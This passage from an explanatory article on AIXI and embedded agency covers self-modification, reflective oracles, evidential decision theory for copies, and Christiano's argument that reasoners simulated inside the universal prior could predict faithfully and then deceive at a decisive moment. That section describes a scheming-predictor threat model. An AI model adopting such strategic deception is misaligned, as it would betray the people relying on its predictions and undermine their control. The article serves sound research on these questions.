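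Bensinger accepted in the discussion that his criticism would be badly wrong if AIXI started without a conception of death but eventually arrived at one. The examples make it plausible that AIXI could learn to avoid most fatal accidents if it first survives enough partial ones, though it couldn't learn from a first accident that killed it. They don't show that it would reach the right view of its own death.

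Learning about its own hardware could even create a new problem. In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered an agent that sends its actions along one wire and receives its inputs along another. He assumed that finding both wires takes 10,000 bits once a program contains a description of the universe. Two kinds of program can then explain the agent's history:

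1. One simulates the universe, replaces the signal on the output wire with the agent's chosen action, and prints what arrives on the input wire.
2. The other simulates the universe without interfering and prints what arrives on the input wire. The simulated universe already contains the agent's computer, which sends the right signals by itself.

The second program is shorter because it doesn't need to locate the output wire. If it is 4,000 bits shorter, it has 2^4,000 times the weight of the first. Both programs fit the past perfectly, but the second predicts the same future whatever action the agent feeds into it. An agent that trusted it would conclude that its choices made no difference and might do anything. The argument requires a program that can simulate the agent's own computer, which is impossible for exact AIXI, so it applies only to approximations. For these, a more accurate model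 of the hardware need not lead to better decisions.

### Changes to its own code

AIXI assumes that it will always choose its actions by the same equation. An AIXI researcher who replied anonymously to Bensinger argued that it could still learn about many modifications. Suppose someone tampers with the machine after step 718, so that the command to move the left arm moves the right arm. To AIXI, this is an environment in which the command has a new effect, and many of its programs describe such environments. AIXI would think it had given the old command, see the wrong arm move, and adjust.

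This works for changes to the wiring between the agent and its body, but not for changes to the calculation that chooses the commands. If a cosmic ray alters the stored program, AIXI's hypotheses cannot represent that its future choices will be worse. AIXI might protect the computer anyway, because it had learned that a machine sending useful signals increased its rewards. One defender suggested that AIXI could treat its own hardware as an ally with the same aims. But AIXI would be relying on an observed pattern, which may not hold for a kind of damage it has never seen.

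In 2014 Nate Soares, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, described games in which this blind spot makes AIXItl lose reward. In one, another agent offers a profitable trade, but only if AIXItl first rewrites its own code so that it must carry out its side. AIXItl's actions cannot change its source code, so it misses a profit that a simple program written for this game could collect by making the change.

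A second game uses the waste heat that every computation produces. Two agents can cooperate, but one could also cheat by doing a large calculation. The other measures the heat and refuses to cooperate if it suspects such a calculation. AIXItl runs so many policies in every cycle that it gives off a lot of heat even when it doesn't plan to cheat. AIXItl chooses actions only by their effects, but the other agent also reacts to the computation behind them.

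A similar problem arises when another machine can inspect the agent's code. Suppose the machine rewards only an agent that has permanently rewritten itself to do nothing. AIXItl may find a policy that rewrites itself in this way, and then copy that policy's actions. It will stand still as required, but its own code will keep searching through policies, so it gets no reward.

Soares objected to the obvious repair of connecting AIXItl's output to its own source code, because the result would no longer be AIXItl and Hutter's theorem would no longer apply to it. The agent would also start without knowing which changes were safe, so it would probably break itself at once. One reader proposed running AIXItl on a virtual machine that restores a backup after each experiment. AIXItl could then write and test new programs without destroying itself, but it would not recognize the backup as itself, and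 anyone able to alter the backup could still damage AIXItl.

Defenders replied, correctly, that these games are contrived, and that for every game in which AIXItl does badly one can invent another in which its rivals do. Soares's narrower point was that Hutter's guarantee for AIXItl assumes the agent affects its environment only through its actions, and no physical computer meets that condition exactly. Better approximations of AIXI would therefore not remove the problem.

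### Making room for equals

When two AIXIs play each other, each faces an environment that contains an uncomputable agent. Each may give no weight to the true hypothesis, so the convergence theorem no longer guarantees that their predictions become accurate. Game theorists call the missing condition a **grain of truth**, which means that an agent's prior must give positive probability to what the other players really do.

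Basing the prior on more powerful computers does not solve this by itself. These could be machines with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. As the mailing-list post *is induction unformalizable?* points out, a prior based on any type of computer gives zero probability to more powerful types. An AIXI that weighed all the programs of the more powerful machines would need a still more powerful machine, so it would remain one level above everything in its hypotheses.

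A **reflective oracle** avoids this regress by sometimes answering at random. It is asked whether a program, which can toss coins and consult the same oracle, outputs 1 with a probability greater than some number p. It answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer either way, with any odds.

The oracle must sometimes answer at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong, because always answering yes makes the program always output 0, and always answering no makes it always output 1. If the oracle instead answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, where the rules allow a random answer, so there is no contradiction. A fixed-point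 theorem, of the type that John Nash used to prove that games have equilibria, guarantees that consistent odds exist for all programs at once.

Yudkowsky's institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI in 2015. The following year, Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem. They constructed a class of policies that includes every computable policy and the best policies for agents whose priors cover that same class. Each agent can therefore assign a positive probability to the other agents' actual policies, even though those agents are also reasoning about it.

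An agent that predicts well can still play badly, because it can stop exploring too soon, as AIXI does. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved a stronger result for agents that use Thompson sampling. When several of these agents share any unknown computable environment, their play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than a tiny amount by changing its policy alone. They also showed that a computer can approximate the construction to any desired accuracy, though not in a practical amount of time.

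This result makes it possible for an agent to model its equals, but an agent that does so correctly can still lose Yudkowsky's game. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect. The agent also still has to understand its own choice as a fact about the world.

### Putting the agent inside the world

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) gave the first formal measure of intelligence for an agent that is fully part of its environment. The environment runs the agent's code, may change it at any time, and limits the time and memory it can use. The designer therefore chooses only the program to put into the world at the start. Everything the program does after that, including rewriting itself, is part of what the environment does. The measure ranks starting programs by the expected value of what follows.

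This definition resolves the anvil problem because a program that drops an anvil on itself stops being run by the environment and so scores badly. But the measure only ranks programs from outside and does not specify how an embedded program should reason. The designer who searches for the best program stands outside the world, as AIXI did.

*Embedded Agency* describes the unsolved problems that an embedded agent faces. The agent has to make choices even though its choice is already a fact about the world it is modelling. It needs a model of the world small enough to fit inside that world. It may have to build or become a smarter successor and make sure the successor keeps its goals. It also has to prevent its own parts from working against one another.

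The first of these can go wrong when an agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. In AIXI's equation, each action is an input to the environment, so comparing two actions is easy. An embedded agent that knows its own code may be able to prove which action it will take. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. If the agent can prove that it will take the five, it can also prove that taking the ten would bring nothing, which seems to justify taking the five. Researchers have found formal versions in which this reasoning leads an agent to take the five. *Embedded Agency* is an informal survey of such obstacles and offers no finished replacement for AIXI.

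In 2025 Cole Wyeth, a researcher at the University of Waterloo, and Hutter set out to formalise the common complaints about AIXI as an embedded agent and prove that the failures occur. They concentrated on a variant that applies the universal prior to the whole history of actions, observations and rewards, so that it predicts its own actions too. Standard AIXI takes its actions as given and uses its programs to predict only observations and rewards. The variant seems to put the agent into its own hypotheses, but it brings back the problem of computability. The agent chooses its actions by an uncomputable calculation, so there may be no program for the true source of the history, and the usual proof of convergence fails.

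Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, combined this kind of self-prediction with reflective oracles in November 2025. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a hypothesis is a "universe", which describes the agent, its surroundings and any other agents together. The agent works in four steps:

1. It starts with a prior over universes that favours short descriptions.
2. It updates the weights on everything that happens, including its own actions.
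3. For each action open to it, it asks what it would expect to follow if it learned that it had taken that action.
4. It takes the action with the best expected result and adds this to the evidence.

The third step is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that the agent would most like to learn it had taken. It gives a different answer from AIXI in the game against a copy. If the agent is 90% sure that the other player will make the same choice, then with the payoffs above, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. The agent cooperates whenever it is more than 5/7 (about 71%) sure that the choices will match.

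The prior gives the agent a reason to expect other agents to behave similarly. Describing a universe with two unrelated agents takes two programs, perhaps of 1,000 bits each. If the agents are copies, the description needs only one program and a short instruction to use it twice, so it is almost 1,000 bits shorter. Meulemans and colleagues proved that a Solomonoff prior over universes always makes the agent's policy informative about its environment, because simple universes reuse the same parts. Yudkowsky had stated the Golden Law as a separate principle, but here it follows partly from the preference for short programs.

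They also proved that if the true universe has a positive weight, which the reflective oracles ensure, such agents' predictions converge and their behaviour approaches a "subjective embedded equilibrium". In this equilibrium, each agent does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. Mutual cooperation between copies of an agent can be such an equilibrium.

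In a subjective equilibrium, as with AIXI, evidence corrects an agent's beliefs about the actions it takes but may never correct its beliefs about the actions it avoids. Two agents that wrongly believe cooperation would be disastrous can keep defecting without ever seeing evidence against that belief. Meulemans and colleagues also define a stricter equilibrium based on the true similarities between agents, but their convergence result is for the subjective one.

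Evidential decision theory is also controversial. In a standard objection, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both a liking for cigarettes and lung cancer. Choosing to smoke would then be evidence of having the gene, so the theory seems to favor abstaining, even though abstaining would not change one's genes. Defenders answer that someone who already knows they like cigarettes learns nothing more about their genes from the choice. The evidential answer is much more attractive for exact copies, since each copy's decision comes from the same calculation.

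This framework deals best with the problem of modelling other agents as capable as the agent itself. It also helps when the agent's code can change, because an agent that predicts its own later actions does not have to assume that they will always follow the same rule. It can expect a damaged version of itself to act badly. But actions and observations still alternate in fixed cycles through fixed channels, and the agent depends on an oracle that no physical machine could contain. Meulemans and colleagues see the framework's practical value in explaining systems such as language models, which already learn to predict actions and observations together.

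### Reasoners inside the hypotheses

AIXI and Solomonoff's predictor look at their hypotheses from outside, but some hypotheses may contain minds that try to influence them. Christiano set out this possibility in 2016. A program in the universal prior can simulate an entire universe, because the prior penalises length and ignores running time. If intelligent beings evolve in that universe, they may work out that someone elsewhere is using the program's output to make predictions. The argument has five premises:

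1. Some short programs simulate universes in which intelligent beings evolve and gain control of enormous computing power.
2. Some of these beings want to influence other universes and realise that the universal prior gives them a way to do it.
3. They can find a part of their universe that a short program would read as its output, and write whatever they like there.
4. They can simulate other universes well enough to reproduce the data that a predictor there has seen. Their program therefore survives every update.
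5. Their program has at least as much weight as the honest explanation of the data.

If all five hold, the beings can predict accurately for years and then give a false prediction when an important decision depends on it.

The fifth premise is the most surprising, since a universe full of scheming beings sounds more complicated than the honest explanation. Christiano argues that the honest explanation has to describe the laws of physics and then locate the data, for instance by specifying one camera on one planet. The simulated beings also have to pick out that physics and that camera, but they can ignore almost all the alternatives because they care only about data on which somebody bases an important decision using the universal prior.

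Suppose the honest program needs 500 bits for the physics and 300 to find the camera. The beings' universe, together with the rule for reading its output, takes 150 bits. If only one in 2^200 of the possible data streams, weighted by the prior, feeds an important decision, concentrating on those streams saves the beings 200 bits:

| | Honest program | Simulated beings |
|---|---|---|
| Their own universe and output rule | 0 bits | 150 bits |
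| Our physics and the camera | 800 bits | 800 − 200 = 600 bits |
| Total | 800 bits | 750 bits |

The beings would have 2^50 times the weight of the honest program. If the saving were only 100 bits, their total would be 850 bits and the honest program would outweigh them by 2^50. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, so the argument shows that the beings could outweigh the honest program but not that they are likely to.

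The convergence theorem limits how often the beings can lie. For an 800-bit source, the total squared error is at most about 555, plus the constant. A confident false prediction adds nearly 2, so there can be only about 277. Each exposed lie also eliminates the program that produced it. This limit would be reassuring in weather forecasting, but a single false prediction could cause serious harm if an agent used it to decide whether to run an unknown program or hand over control of a weapon.

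There are several objections to the argument's premises. The beings may be unable to tell which universal machine the predictor uses, and so may not know where a short program would look for output. They would then have to divide their influence among many possible machines and targets, which would reduce their weight. Different civilisations may also want different false predictions and partly cancel each other out, though Christiano allows that they could bargain and act together.

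A more basic objection is that no one in our universe can compute the universal prior, so no important decision here depends on its exact values. The beings would have to try to influence universes with more powerful computers, or people who use approximations. A practical approximation limits running time, and simulating a civilisation that simulates our world takes far longer than simulating our world directly. A prior that penalises slow programs would therefore put the beings at a great disadvantage, although it would also penalise a true theory of physics that is slow to compute.

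The choice of universal machine offers another defence. On a machine with our laws of physics built in, the honest program would lose most of its 500 bits. The beings' program would also get shorter, because they could refer to the same laws when choosing what to simulate, but it would still need bits to specify their own universe. The honest program would still need many bits to locate the camera. Bensinger had traced a related difficulty to the fact that Solomonoff induction looks for programs that would print the data. He wanted an agent to look instead for the simplest lawful world that contains something like itself. Such an agent would still have to work out where in that world it was, and would need a rule for weighing the possible places.
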